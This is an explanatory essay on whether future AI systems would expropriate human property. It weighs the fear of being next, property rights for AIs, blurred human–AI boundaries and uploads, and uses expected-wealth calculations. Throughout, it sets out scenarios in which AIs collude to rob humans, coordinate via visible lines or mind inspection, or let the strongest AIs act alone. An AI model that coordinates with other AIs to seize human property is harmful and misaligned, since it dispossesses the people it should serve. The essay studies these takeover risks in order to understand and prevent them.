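# Blurred boundaries between humans and AIs as a protection against expropriation

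## Why AIs might respect human property, and why they might rob only humans

Expropriation means taking property from its owners without their consent or fair payment, by force or by changing the law. Revolutionary governments have done it to landowners, and conquering armies have done it to whole peoples. Some researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) worry that AI systems will one day do it to humanity. They imagine systems much more capable than humans doing nearly all the work in the economy, while humans have no labour worth buying but still own land, buildings and company shares.

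People disagree about whether human owners would keep what they have. Some expect to trade shares in today's AI companies for moons and galaxies, a view that Simon Lermen, in *On Owning Galaxies*, attributes to "a huge lack of imagination". Others think superhuman AIs would take everything. A third position is that AIs might respect human property even if they aren't kind, because they would want secure property for themselves and could not rob humans without putting their own property in doubt. Critics answer that AIs could rob only humans. That answer works if everyone can tell who counts as human, so it matters whether the boundary between humans and AIs is clear or blurred.

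### Why a thief might hold back

A first calculation suggests that AIs would gain by taking human property. As Katja Grace explains in *Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, a creature able to take a human's property would seem to gain by doing so whenever the property's value, minus the cost of the theft, exceeds the value of whatever the human would have produced with it. Once AIs do every job better and more cheaply, the human's output is worth little, so AIs would seem to gain by stealing almost anything worth more than the cost of stealing it.

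The economist Robin Hanson, who was already writing about the problem in 1994, thinks this leaves out how everyone else would react to the theft. He suggests thinking about powerful AIs the way one would think about the locals in a country to retire to. Retirees mainly need the locals to obey the law and leave their savings alone. Since retirees have few skills to sell, it hardly matters whether the locals want those skills, or what the locals value in general. Humans among far more capable machines would be in much the same position. If the machines kept the peace with humans under the same law they used among themselves, a human's "retirement income" would buy a comfortable life in a very rich world.

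AIs might respect the property even of people who contribute nothing, for a reason Hanson (2009) illustrates in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*. Short people could kill all the tall people, but they don't, because blond people might be killed next and nobody knows where the killing would stop. The same reasoning explains why workers don't dispossess retirees, though they easily could. A first robbery is hard to organise, so the victims must own enough to make it worthwhile. Once people have organised one, the next is easier, and every remaining group has more reason to expect its own turn. The fear of being next is an agent's expectation that, after one group has lost its property, a later robbery may reach the agent itself. It gives even those who profit from the first robbery a reason against it.

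Hanson points out that a group that lives and works among everyone else is harder to rob. Its members hear of the plan early and can retaliate or propose a different victim, and their ruin hurts the people who deal with them. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, or slaves and their masters. The argument is therefore reassuring only if AIs grow powerful gradually and peacefully, inside human society and under its law.

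The comparison with retirees is weak, though, because workers expect to grow old and most have parents, while no AI expects to become a human. If retirees are safe mainly because workers who robbed them could expect to be robbed in their own old age, something else in the AIs' situation would have to give them a similar reason not to rob humans.

### Alaska, and the AIs that will be obsolete

Guive Assadi tries to supply it in *The case for AI property rights*. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to the leading AI developers. The essay, last edited in January 2026, proposes giving AIs the right to earn wages and own property, so that they have something to lose if the property system collapses.

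The proposal relies on the idea of a focal point (or Schelling point), an option that many agents pick without communicating because each expects the others to pick it. For example, two friends who lose each other in a strange town may both walk to the main station without having arranged it. Assadi considers secure property a focal point. Owners leave each other's goods alone as long as they expect the others to do the same, and this can work without affection, shared values, a balance of military power or even direct trade.

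Everything in Alaska, excluding federal property, is worth roughly a trillion dollars. The other forty-nine states could amend the constitution, strip Alaskans of all rights and divide the proceeds, which would come to about $3,000 for each remaining American. Alaska could not stop them by force. Assadi grants that they hold back partly out of fellow feeling, but argues that the larger reason is that no owner in any state would feel safe afterwards. People who expect to lose what they build stop working and investing, so even the winners would find little to buy.

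Assadi's evidence that expropriation would do real damage is Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned the peasants' produce and eliminated private trade. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi said that industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60 percent of their people. A world war and a civil war caused some of this. A bigger problem with the example is that the Bolsheviks took property from nearly everybody, so hardly anyone had reason to feel exempt. The example is good evidence that a complex economy needs property, but much weaker evidence that robbing one identifiable group would do comparable harm to the robbers.

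Salib and Goldstein (2026) defend AI rights on the ground that AIs with rights would gain from trading with humans, whose labour they would still want to buy. Assadi's argument does not need that assumption. Even if humans were pure rentiers, living only on what they own, robbing them would weaken the property rights on which the AIs rely.

Filan was not convinced. A Californian can imagine being in an Alaskan's place, but an AI that does all the useful work has little in common with humans who do none, so it might see no reason to take their fate as a warning.

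Assadi answers by imagining three grades of AI, labelled A, B and C in the interview from weakest to strongest. Suppose the AIs rob humans because humans have become useless. The A models can see that better models will make them useless too, while they still hold the savings from their working years, so they have the same reason to object as a retiree. C models too strong for anyone to rob might still hesitate, because the weaker AIs could respond with something like a general strike or demand higher wages for the added risk. Filan pointed out that the strongest AIs could kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the freed computers, a temptation that human conquerors never had. Assadi replied that computers are easier to wreck than land, so AIs under threat could destroy them, and that there may always be demand for small, cheap models to do repetitive work.

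A rough calculation shows how much risk of being robbed later would deter an AI from robbing humans. Suppose humans own a share *h* of all wealth, and the AIs would divide it in proportion to what each already has. An AI with wealth *w* would then hold *w*/(1 − *h*). Suppose also that this is one of the weaker AIs, which was safe before and would gain nothing from further robberies, and let *q* be the chance that a later round takes everything it has. Its expected wealth after robbing the humans is (1 − *q*) × *w*/(1 − *h*), which is more than *w* only if *q* is smaller than *h*. The AI therefore gains by joining in when humans own half of all wealth, unless its own risk rises to fifty percent, but a one percent risk is enough to deter it when they own one percent, even before counting the damage from fighting or the loss of trade.

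So much depends on how rich humans still are when AIs become able to rob them. Assadi told Filan that AIs will end up with most property anyway, by earning and investing. The rest depends on *q*, which AIs could bring close to zero by finding a way to rob humans without threatening anyone else.

### Other places the AIs could settle

Universal property is only one possible focal point. Assadi names three others on which AIs might settle instead:

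- property rights for a single superintelligent AI and for nobody else;
- property rights only for entities with a superhuman ability to coordinate;
- property rights only for AIs, simply because they are AIs.

The argument fails if a single AI dominates, because there would be no other AIs to frighten by robbing humans. Assadi therefore has to assume that there are many AIs and that none is in command, and thinks this likely because AI will probably not advance in one sudden burst. The essay puts the chance of a "software intelligence explosion", in which AIs improve AI software faster and faster while the stock of chips stays fixed, at 5 to 10 percent. Without one, AIs would spend a long period strong in some skills and weak in others. During that time they would earn, save and sign contracts within the human property system, and they would still be part of it when human labour lost its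 value.

Two further conditions came up in the interview. AI has to keep improving, so that each generation can expect to fall behind, and AIs must not hate humans in particular. Assadi put the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement at 5 to 10 percent even if people followed the advice and gave AIs property rights, and at perhaps double that if they did not. Filan established that Assadi worried most about a single AI overtaking everyone else. Even with secure property rights, humans could still lose their property lawfully to an AI that writes better contracts than they do and advertising they cannot resist.

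Hanson and Assadi want AI to develop gradually because this gives AIs wealth of their own, under the same courts and contracts as everyone else's. Some people doubt that gradual development helps at all. In the comments under *The Problem*, a 2025 statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on why smarter-than-human AI would be catastrophic, one participant compares the situation to a city raising a hundred dragons over a decade under different owners. The city still has to hope that lessons from small dragons hold for large ones. That is a fair point about whether people can learn to control AIs in time, but it doesn't address Hanson and Assadi's reason for wanting gradual development.

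Super-coordinators would be so good at making binding deals that they no longer needed property as a convention. Assadi expects AIs to bargain better than people but not perfectly, since they will still hide information from one another and struggle to commit their future selves. On this view, a gap in skill is not enough to provoke robbery. Amazon uses legal and technical systems that a man selling ice cream on the beach could not follow, and it doesn't take his cart. But Amazon is subject to a state that is stronger than it and would punish the theft, while AIs at the top of the world economy might have only each other to restrain them.

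The remaining alternative is a property system that protects only AIs. This would be outgroup expropriation, in which one group takes another's property while keeping property secure among its own members. It is by far the hardest of the three alternatives to rule out, because it could happen even if AIs are numerous, develop slowly, and bargain no better than people do. The AIs would still get everything they want from a property system. They would need only a rule about whose property can be taken that every AI can see and trusts the others to follow. A blurred boundary between humans and AIs would disrupt this alternative more directly than the other two.

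### Robbing humans alone

Another participant in the same online discussion supported the critics with the precedent of American slavery. From the 1700s to the mid-1800s, Americans had strong property norms and a working rule of law, yet white Americans owned black Americans and took what they produced. White farmers had little reason to worry that this exception for one race would threaten their own farms. The participant argued that such an arrangement is stable when the stronger group has the force to impose it and some mark that lets its members act together without turning on each other. It may even leave them better off in purely selfish terms. The line between AIs and humans seemed clear enough to this participant to serve as that mark.

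The reply in that exchange was that coalitions are not so simple. White Germans fought white Englishmen who barely differed from them, and each side looked for allies among distant foreigners. This is a reason not to assume that AIs will line up against humans, but it does not explain why American slavery lasted for generations. Although people often divide along less visible lines, a coalition that has formed around the most visible one can still last.

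Assadi's historical examples give mixed support to the idea that fear of being next protects property. Under Andrew Jackson, the United States broke its treaties with the Cherokees and drove them off their land. Assadi calls this irrational, because it taught other tribes not to trust American promises and made later wars worse. But those costs came from other Native Americans, the group that was losing its land. The example includes no white landowners who concluded that the government would take their land next. The story of Martin Niemöller, the Lutheran pastor behind the lines that begin "First they came", fits the fear of being next much better. Niemöller had supported Hitler and did not object to discrimination against Jews, but he had assumed it would not extend to Christians of recent Jewish ancestry. He turned against the regime when it began to target them, including some in his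 own congregation.

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, supports the critics' case with an analogy. Someone who sees a man collect eggs from a hen in his barn does not decide that the man is a thief and refuse to do business with him. Similarly, the page argues, one AI could watch another take human property and see no threat to its own. AIs might also be able to inspect each other's minds, in which case they would not have to guess whether another AI would rob them.

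The comparison with hens matters because the fear of being next depends on what onlookers infer. If they all put the victim in a different class from themselves, they have no reason for alarm. But hens have never owned property, while humans would start out with deeds, accounts and shares in the same registers as the AIs' own. According to Assadi, this shared origin separates the human case from that of farm animals. Animals also cannot understand offers or contracts.

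Filan gave the more awkward example of pigs. People kill them without worrying about setting a precedent for AIs, which may one day be as far above people as people are above pigs. Assadi conceded that the fear of being next has not protected pigs, but replied that most people have never thought about more powerful successors, whereas AIs will know that more AIs are coming. This distinction is reasonable, but the best-known case of a species with such a vast advantage over others still supports the critics.

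Yudkowsky and Soares also ask their readers to picture a city whose laws give most of the property, and all the big decisions, to mice. If Anyone Builds It treats an eventual takeover by the human residents as easy to predict, even though nobody could say when it would happen. In the terms of the sum above, *h* is close to one in this city, so even a large fear of being next would not hold the residents back. If Assadi is right that AIs will already own most things, the mice own only a few houses and the residents would gain little by taking them. The two sides therefore disagree partly about who will own most of the property.

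Assadi also argues that AIs would not necessarily unite against humans in the first place. Most ways of dividing the world never lead to war, and mixed coalitions of humans and AIs seem as natural as a coalition of all AIs. Denying AIs rights would make the division between AIs and humans stand out. Slave revolts have ended in indiscriminate killing of free people, as in Haiti in 1804, when Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the deaths of all the French. Granting AIs property may well make them less likely to choose this division, but it does not settle whether the division would hold if they did.

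Suppose AIs rob humans of everything, and an old model that has savings but no more work sees this happen. It could equally conclude that only humans may be robbed, or that anyone who no longer earns a living may be, in which case it should start hiding its money. It can feel secure only if it draws the first conclusion, the other AIs do too, and they all agree about who is human. It is therefore uncertain whether AIs could rob only humans without putting their own property at risk.

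## The argument that an unclear line protects humans

If AIs can rob humans safely only when they agree on who is human, humans might be safer without that agreement. This idea developed from a 1994 essay about a different threat.

### Where the argument came from

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) is about uploads rather than AIs. An upload is a mind made by scanning a particular human's brain and running a copy of it on a computer. Hanson expected uploads to copy themselves quickly, often with borrowed money, and to take over most jobs. They might then refuse to repay their loans and seize everyone else's capital.

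Hanson replied in an essay that people could worry about almost any group in this way. Today's children could refuse to repay their student loans or to pay for their parents' Social Security. Most societies contain many groups that could take over if their members coordinated, but such revolts are rare. The essay also introduced the example of short people who spare the tall, both because they fear what would follow and because some of their best friends are tall.

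Hanson wanted uploads to live and work with ordinary people, and to lend and sell through the same institutions, in order to keep the peace. He thought it would be unwise to banish uploads to space or the sea, tax them especially heavily or treat them as property, and a footnote extends the warning to AIs capable of wanting to revolt. Fifteen years later, *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* applied the passage to robots. Neither essay suggests that humans would be safer if nobody could tell them apart from machines.

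The example of height still gives the argument some support. Height varies continuously, so a man of average height who hears of a plot to kill tall people can't be sure which side he is on. If the plotters promise to stop at six feet, he may wonder whether they will later lower the cutoff to five foot ten. Hanson's short people worry instead that the killers will move on to another trait, such as hair colour. An unclear line adds the worry that the killers will target more people by the same trait.

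Katja Grace's *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* makes the line between humans and AIs part of its argument. On Grace's account, law works because a very large group of people commit to defending whoever is attacked, so anyone strong enough to dominate a neighbour still faces a stronger opponent. People who want to break this pact and rob a minority need the support of people who together hold most of the power. They have to recruit in secret, because anyone they approach might report them, and anyone who merely keeps quiet risks punishment too. The larger the plot, the more likely somebody will notice.

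Plotters who could succeed would still have reason to fear being next. Grace points out that this fear can protect the minority even if many of them are confident of staying on the winning side, because the others' reluctance makes a majority harder to assemble. This protection does not depend on compassion, although Grace accepts that compassion may be part of why people leave weak minorities alone today.

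A clean division of society weakens both protections. When everyone can see two sides, a member of the stronger side who attacks can expect the others on that side to follow. Joining becomes safer, and staying out may become dangerous. The attackers can rely on shared expectations instead of recruiting in secret, which might have exposed them. A clean division also makes the robbery look like a special case. If no equally obvious boundary divides the winners, they have less reason to think they will be next, and the original boundary can serve as "a good stopping point on a slippery slope".

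Grace concludes, in a single sentence, that humans might be better off among a vast range of different robots and robot-human amalgams, which would obscure the line between humans and robots. Grace adds that ordinary trade and friendship would make it less obvious who would side with whom, and that separate laws for humans and robots would be a terrible idea. Grace doesn't say how unclear the line would have to be or what would stop the robots from drawing another one.

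A participant in a later online discussion argued that if AIs come to dominate the economy through a fairly continuous and peaceful transition, any regime that later wants to exclude humans will struggle to decide where to draw the line. The participant conceded that a violent takeover would be different. In a peaceful transition, the line becomes less clear over time, because each year in which humans and AIs share companies, contracts and courts creates more cases that a later regime would have to sort.

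Assadi draws a similar conclusion from past conquests. On this view, robbery is most likely if a sharply separate and extremely powerful society of AIs suddenly meets human society, and less likely if many kinds of AI develop gradually inside organisations that also include humans. The closest historical match to such a sudden meeting is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia about 12,000 years ago. Its people lost most of their technology, and the Europeans who arrived around 1800 found no authorities to negotiate with. They slaughtered many of the Tasmanians and moved the survivors to a penal colony. In Mexico, by contrast, Assadi told Filan, the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles after the conquest.

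The comparison is weak evidence that unclear lines protect people. The Spaniards could tell who was an Aztec, and they let some Aztecs keep their rank because it made the country easier to run. Tasmania also differed from Mexico in its technology and its lack of a government, and either difference could explain the worse outcome there.

### The four premises

Written out in steps, the argument is as follows:

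1. AIs will rob humans only if enough of them, weighted by power, expect to keep their own property afterwards.
2. They can expect this only if there is a dividing line that all of them can see and agree on.
3. Borderline cases, meaning beings or assets that reasonable agents would sort differently, remove any such line between humans and AIs.
4. Enough AIs will therefore refuse to take part.

*Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* and Grace's essay both rely on the idea that robbers care about their own safety after the robbery. *Against Coercion* (2026) restates this idea and proposes legal personhood for AIs, including ownership of the computers they run on and of their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. According to the paper, a superintelligent AI would stay loyal to this arrangement because it would gain protection against other AIs as well as against humans. AIs that enforced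 the arrangement could also match the speed of any AI that broke it. This is a good reason for AIs to want such an arrangement among themselves, but not to include humans in it unless leaving them out would be difficult.

Expropriation might also begin without a majority of AIs deciding on it. Filan imagined many AIs, each with a 0.5 percent chance of attempting it even though it isn't rational. If they acted independently, the chance of at least one attempt would be about 39 percent with a hundred AIs and about 92 percent with five hundred. If one succeeded, the others would have less reason to hold back. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, but thought that AIs might police one another to protect the system, as the United States should have policed the settlers who moved onto Cherokee land. Filan remarked that the United States would have found it hard to police its own president, Andrew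 Jackson.

Grace's account of law suggests a better reply: a lone thief succeeds only if the majority lets it. But the argument then has to assume more, because joining a plot is risky, whereas ignoring a theft from somebody else usually does a bystander no harm. The fear of being next would protect humans from rogue AIs only if it were strong enough to make the other AIs give something up to defend the humans.

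Work in political science supports the claim that robbers need a visible line. *Why Ethnic Politics and "Pork" Tend to Go Together* (Fearon 1999) considers coalitions that form to capture "pork", the money and jobs that politicians hand to their supporters. Such a coalition wants to stay small so that each winner gets more. It needs some way to tell winners from losers, or the losers will join. Ethnicity works well because people can't easily change it. Fearon's winners use the line to keep latecomers out, while Grace's winners use it to reassure themselves about one another. A visible trait that nobody can change would serve both purposes.

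AIs that could inspect each other's minds might not need such a line. *If Anyone Builds It* adds that they might redesign themselves to be visibly trustworthy to other AIs, or build a third AI together that both sides trust. Assadi doubts that inspection would work well, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves and one party could hide a back door in the shared AI.

Even if AIs could read each other's minds perfectly, borderline beings would still have reason to fear expropriation. An AI might sincerely intend never to rob another AI and still regard a particular upload as human. The upload would have to find out where every powerful AI drew the line, and then worry about the next generation of AIs, whose minds don't exist yet. Mind-reading would reassure most AIs, who wouldn't have this worry because nobody could mistake them for humans.

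An unclear line between humans and AIs gives no protection against expropriation through laws that apply to everyone equally. AIs could take human property by raising taxes on land and other wealth until no one could live on savings alone, which would ruin only those who earned nothing. When somebody proposed this in an online exchange about AI and property, the reply was that others could then do the same to the AIs that had voted for it. That should worry an AI that expects to become obsolete and live on its savings, but not one that expects to earn forever. In neither case does it matter whether anyone can tell humans from AIs.

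### Four kinds of unclear line

A "blurred boundary" between humans and AIs could mean several things, and some of them would hinder expropriation much more than others.

An unclear line may mean one with no sharp cut-off. A row of minds could start with an ordinary human, continue with an exact upload of that human, and then change the upload a little at a time until nothing of the original brain is left. No single change seems large enough to turn a human into an AI. Any cut-off would be arbitrary, and a mind just beyond it could fear that the others will move it later. But societies already manage with arbitrary cut-offs. The voting age is arbitrary, yet everyone knows who may vote, and forty-year-olds don't worry that it will rise enough to exclude them. Minds far from the cut-off would be similarly unworried.

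Another possibility is mixed membership, where one person or team has both human and AI parts. Suppose a scientist does half of her thinking with an AI that has worked with nobody else for twenty years. Everyone may agree which part is the brain and which is the computer, and still disagree about whether the pair is human. Robbing the scientist would destroy much of what makes the AI useful. Mixed membership therefore gives particular AIs a stake in particular humans, which is close to what Hanson wanted from integration. It protects only humans who have such partners, and only while the AI would lose more than it gains by switching to another human or working alone.

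Entangled ownership can make it unclear which assets belong to humans, even when everyone knows who is human. For example, an AI might manage a fund for human pensioners, the fund might own part of a company, and the company might owe money to other AIs. Anyone who tried to seize the humans' share would have to trace it through all these claims, and mistakes would harm AIs. The strength of this protection depends on how ownership is recorded. If a register lists every human shareholder by name, expropriators can cancel those shares without disrupting the company's business.

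Finally, AIs and humans may share an origin, because developers train AIs on human writing and behaviour. An AI might then see itself as a descendant of humanity, or even as a member of it. This could affect how AIs feel about humans, but it does little to blur the line between them, just as descent doesn't make children hard to tell from their parents. If all AIs shared this origin, it also wouldn't make one AI more exposed to expropriation than another.

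AIs could leave every doubtful case alone and take property only from those whom everybody counts as human. People can tell noon from midnight even though nobody can say exactly when dusk begins. If billions of unmodified humans still held property in their own names, AIs could take it without first deciding what to do about uploads or scientists with AI partners. This is the most serious objection to the claim that borderline cases remove the line, because it holds even if those cases are real.

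Caselli and Coleman (2013), in *On the Theory of Ethnic Conflict*, give a reason to think that the plan would work less well than it seems. In their model, after one group seizes a country's wealth, members of the losing group try to pass as winners, for example by applying for land titles, mining concessions or government jobs. Each one who succeeds dilutes the winners' shares, so a group that foresees this has less to gain from attacking. Conflict is therefore less likely where passing is easy and more likely where it is nearly impossible, as with differences of skin colour. Religion and language fall somewhere in between.

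If AIs spared the doubtful cases, humans would have a strong reason to become one. They could upload themselves, bind their affairs to an AI partner or put their savings in an AI's name. A more generous exemption would therefore leave less to take. Caselli and Coleman even find that a very large prize can bring peace, because so many losers would try to pass as members of the winning group that the winners would gain little. In their model, conflict is most likely when the wealth that can be seized is a middling share of the total.

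This deterrent differs from the fear of being next, because an AI that worries about leakage expects a smaller profit but may still feel safe. It could also take precautions against leakage. Caselli and Coleman accept that a group might form even in a fairly homogeneous society if the benefits were large enough. Such a group would tolerate some leakage or spend resources on artificial marks of membership, such as party affiliation. In the count they cite of civil wars between 1945 and 1999, about half were ethnic and roughly a third clearly were not, so people have often found other ways to tell friend from enemy. Borderline cases would thus make robbing humans alone less profitable, but probably not impossible.

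### How much risk would make an AI refuse

It remains to be seen whether enough AIs would refuse. In the earlier calculation, an AI gained by joining the robbery as long as *q*, its risk of being robbed later, was smaller than *h*, the human share of all wealth. Now suppose that the robbery also frightens investors, so that every AI loses a fraction *d* of its wealth. An AI with wealth *w* can then expect to end up with (1 − *q*) × (1 − *d*) × *w*/(1 − *h*), and it gains only if

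(1 − *q*)(1 − *d*) > 1 − *h*.

The table gives the risk below which joining pays. The values of *h* and *d* are illustrations, since nobody knows what they would be.

| Human share of wealth (*h*) | No lost investment (*d* = 0) | *d* = 2% | *d* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | never pays | never pays |
| 5% | 5% | about 3% | never pays |
| 20% | 20% | about 18% | about 11% |
| 50% | 50% | about 49% | about 44% |

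Suppose an AI that helps expropriate humans has a 1 percent chance of being expropriated next if the line between humans and AIs is perfectly clear, and a 4 percent chance if it is unclear. If humans own 5 percent of all wealth and lost investment costs 2 percent, joining is worthwhile only when that chance is below about 3 percent, so the AI joins if the line is clear but not if it is unclear. The AI would join in either case if humans owned half of all wealth, and the lost investment would deter it in either case if they owned only 1 percent. An unclear line therefore makes a difference only when humans own enough to tempt the AIs, but not so much that the AIs would accept a large risk to get it.

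The estimate is optimistic for humans in one respect, because it assumes that an AI would face no risk if it left them alone. An AI may already face some chance of losing everything, in a war or to a stronger rival, and then only the increase in that chance counts. If robbing humans would raise the risk from 10 percent to 12 percent, with *h* at 5 percent and *d* at 2 percent, the AI would still gain slightly by joining. On the other hand, the formula assumes that an AI cares only about its average wealth. A cautious AI would refuse at lower risks than those in the table, and might not accept any added chance of ruin for a few percent more wealth.

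Leakage also reduces what the AIs can take. If half of all human property escapes because its owners have passed as AIs or nobody can trace it, then when humans own 5 percent, the AIs can take only 2.5 percent. With *d* at 2 percent, an AI would gain by joining only if its risk of being next were below about half a percent, so even a little fear of being next would deter it.

All of this concerns a single AI, but whether the robbery happens depends on the AIs that hold most of the power, and they may have the least to fear. Filan described an economy in which the smartest possible AIs do 60 percent of the work, weaker AIs do 40 percent and humans do none. Suppose that power is divided in the same way and that nobody will ever threaten the top AIs, so their *q* is zero. If humans own 5 percent of all wealth and lost investment costs 2 percent, the top AIs end up about 3 percent richer by robbing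 them. If every weaker AI faces a 20 percent risk of being next, the weaker AIs would refuse to take part, but the top AIs would still gain as much and could go ahead without them.

The strongest AIs would also lose the weaker AIs' cooperation. The strikes or wage demands that Assadi thinks possible would increase *d* for the strongest. If wealth falls in proportion to the work done, the weaker AIs could shrink the economy by 5 percent and cancel the gain by withdrawing only an eighth of their labour. An unclear line could therefore protect humans indirectly, by frightening AIs whose work the strongest still need. This fails if the strongest can replace the strikers with copies of themselves, as Filan suspected they might.

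Not every frightened AI would take the humans' side. An upload that suspects others will class it as human could defend humans, or it could join the attack early and hope that the winners will count it as one of their own. That hope would be reasonable if the winners were known for keeping their promises, and borderline beings with little power might see no better option. A million poor uploads might therefore protect humans less than a few very powerful AIs that were unsure which side of the line the others would put them on.

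## Uploads: human minds that run as software

An upload would be harder to classify as human or AI than any other kind of mind. It would remember a human childhood, care about its human family and claim a human's house and savings. It would also run on the same kind of chips as an AI, and with enough chips it could run faster than a human brain and copy itself. How much this ambiguity would help protect other humans from expropriation depends on how much power uploads would have and whose side they would take.

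### How to copy a brain

Neuroscientists call the technique for creating uploads whole brain emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) describes how it would work. Researchers would first record how neurons behave in a living person's brain, using electrodes, or molecules that glow when a cell is active. After the person died, they would preserve the brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph the slices, and trace every neuron and connection. They would then write a program with equations for how each neuron responds to its inputs, adjust the equations until the program reproduced the recorded activity, and connect it to a robotic or simulated body.

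An emulation has to do more than imitate a person. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might write just like the diarist, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make something up. An emulation would reproduce the workings of the brain that stored the memory, so it would find the memory or report that it was missing. It therefore has a much better claim than the language model to be the diarist.

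Slicing destroys the brain, so making an upload would kill the original. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo whose author made rough estimates with an AI model's help, doubts that even a superintelligent AI could scan a living brain in enough detail, because it would have to extract petabytes of data without damaging the tissue. If the original died, they could not dispute the upload's claim to their property. But anyone who owed the original money could argue that the creditor was dead.

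### One woman and her thousand copies

Suppose Ruth, a retired engineer with a pension, a house and an adult daughter, uploads herself. She continues to collect the pension and makes a thousand copies of herself, who all take jobs. If the AIs then decide to seize humans' property, they have to determine whether Ruth counts as human.

If being human requires living cells, neither the uploaded Ruth nor her copies are human. AIs could apply this test easily, at least to anyone without brain implants. If they used it to decide whom to expropriate, they would take the savings of Ruth's biological daughter and leave Ruth's alone.

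If origin decides whether a mind is human, Ruth and all her copies are human, because each of their minds came from a brain that grew up in a human body. But one of the copies might spend a century editing her memories and speeding up her reasoning, until she had little in common with Ruth, and the test has no rule for when her origin would stop counting.

A test of abilities could protect Ruth's copies but not Ruth. If the AIs spare anyone who does useful work, the copies keep their wages while Ruth loses her pension, even though they all started with the same mind. Ruth keeps her pension too if the AIs instead spare any mind that can copy itself.

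Legal identity is just as hard to settle. The pension fund's records name one woman, Ruth, but every copy remembers being her. A court could give the pension to the first upload, split it 1,001 ways, or rule that Ruth died during the scan and her house belongs to her daughter.

| What makes someone count as human | Ruth, living on her pension | A copy with a job | The daughter, who has no job |
|---|---|---|---|
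| Living cells | keeps her property | keeps her property | loses it |
| Origin in a human brain | loses it | loses it, unless she has changed too much | loses it |
| Doing no useful work | loses it | keeps her property | loses it |
| A human name in the records | loses it, if the law says she survived the scan | probably keeps it | loses it |

Ruth is a borderline case because people already disagree about how to classify uploads. Filan counts a digital emulation of a human as a human. In a review for Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan objected to Hanson calling uploads our "descendants" and argued that almost everyone would reserve that word for biological humans.

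But the daughter loses her property under every test. Doubt about Ruth's status protects her only if it gives somebody powerful a reason to oppose the robbery. Ruth and her copies have such a reason, but an AI that was never human doesn't, because it can be confident that nobody will mistake it for Ruth. It might still object, as Assadi suggested, if the robbery threatened its workers or trading partners. For example, an AI that employed five hundred of the copies would care how other AIs classified them.

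### Whether uploads could keep up with AIs

Assadi brought up uploads while defending the claim that AIs would fear becoming obsolete. Someone might object that developers could keep upgrading old AIs so that they always had work. Assadi asked why humans couldn't then have upgrades too.

Filan thought AIs would be easier to upgrade than humans, because their developers can keep a record of the training data and settings and can look at every artificial neuron. Assadi then asked whether a digital emulation would count as human. Filan said it would, and agreed that it should offer much the same advantages as an AI.

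Filan still saw two differences between AIs and uploads. Records of how an AI was made might help it recognise similar AIs, which would make coordination easier. Developers could also design AIs to be easy to upgrade or understand, whereas the brain did not evolve to be either, and uploading wouldn't change its design. Filan called this very speculative, since AI developers had so far mostly made their models bigger and more confusing.

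The 2026 memo supports Filan's doubts. It notes that researchers can see much more of what happens inside a language model than inside a brain. Drugs and small genetic differences change how people think and feel, so making an upload much smarter could change its personality unpredictably. Even without an upgrade, small errors in the rules for how an upload's connections change could leave it "effectively drunk or insane".

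It isn't obvious whether Ruth's daughter should hope that uploads can keep up with AIs. If they can't, they have the same reason as any retiree to fear a first expropriation, but little power to stop it. Uploads that can keep up have more power but less to fear. Uploads would be most useful to other humans while AIs still needed uploads' work but the uploads could see that this need would end.

### Hanson's ems and Caplan's arithmetic

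Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes an economy run by uploads, which he calls ems. Output doubles about once a month, and most ems descend from a small, carefully chosen group of humans. Ordinary humans can no longer earn wages, but they start out owning everything the new economy grows from, so they can live on income from land, shares and patents.

Hanson hopes that ems will let humans keep this property. Ems might rely on the same legal, financial and political systems as humans, or on closely connected ones, and many might have direct social ties to humans. Hanson adds that ems would also retire, and that retired ems would be vulnerable in similar ways to humans.

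This repairs much of the comparison with retirees, because a working em that saw others rob humans could reasonably worry about its own old age. Other features of the book weaken the hope. Its humans live far from the em cities, and Hanson had argued elsewhere that groups living apart are more likely to fight. They are also extremely rich, and Caplan compares them to a group that owns 90 percent of the world's assets. At that share, by the earlier calculation, an em that expected to lose a tenth of its wealth in the disruption would still gain by joining a robbery unless its risk of being robbed next exceeded about 89 percent. Most ems earn close to subsistence wages, so they could not quickly save enough to change these proportions.

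Caplan's main objection is about speed. Ems think so fast that they experience millennia in a single human year. Even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5 percent chance of expropriating humanity, Caplan calculates, the chance per human year would be around 40 percent. Caplan doesn't give the number of generations, but a hundred fits. Each generation leaves humans alone with probability 0.995, so the chance that at least one of a hundred does not is

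1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 39.4 percent.

If a generation lasts 25 years, a hundred generations take 2,500 years, which means that ems think 2,500 times as fast as humans. The result would be very different at other speeds.

| Speed compared with a human brain | Em generations per human year | Risk in one human year | Risk in ten human years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 0.2 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100 times | 4 | 2% | 18% |
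| 1,000 times | 40 | 18% | 87% |
| 2,500 times | 100 | 39% | 99% |

The 2026 memo estimates that, with current connections between chips, a detailed emulation could run at most about five times as fast as a brain. Thousands of chips would have to exchange signals after every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, which limits the speed. If that limit held, Caplan's 0.5 percent per generation would add up to only about 5 percent over fifty human years. Hanson's much faster ems would need better hardware or simpler models of the brain.

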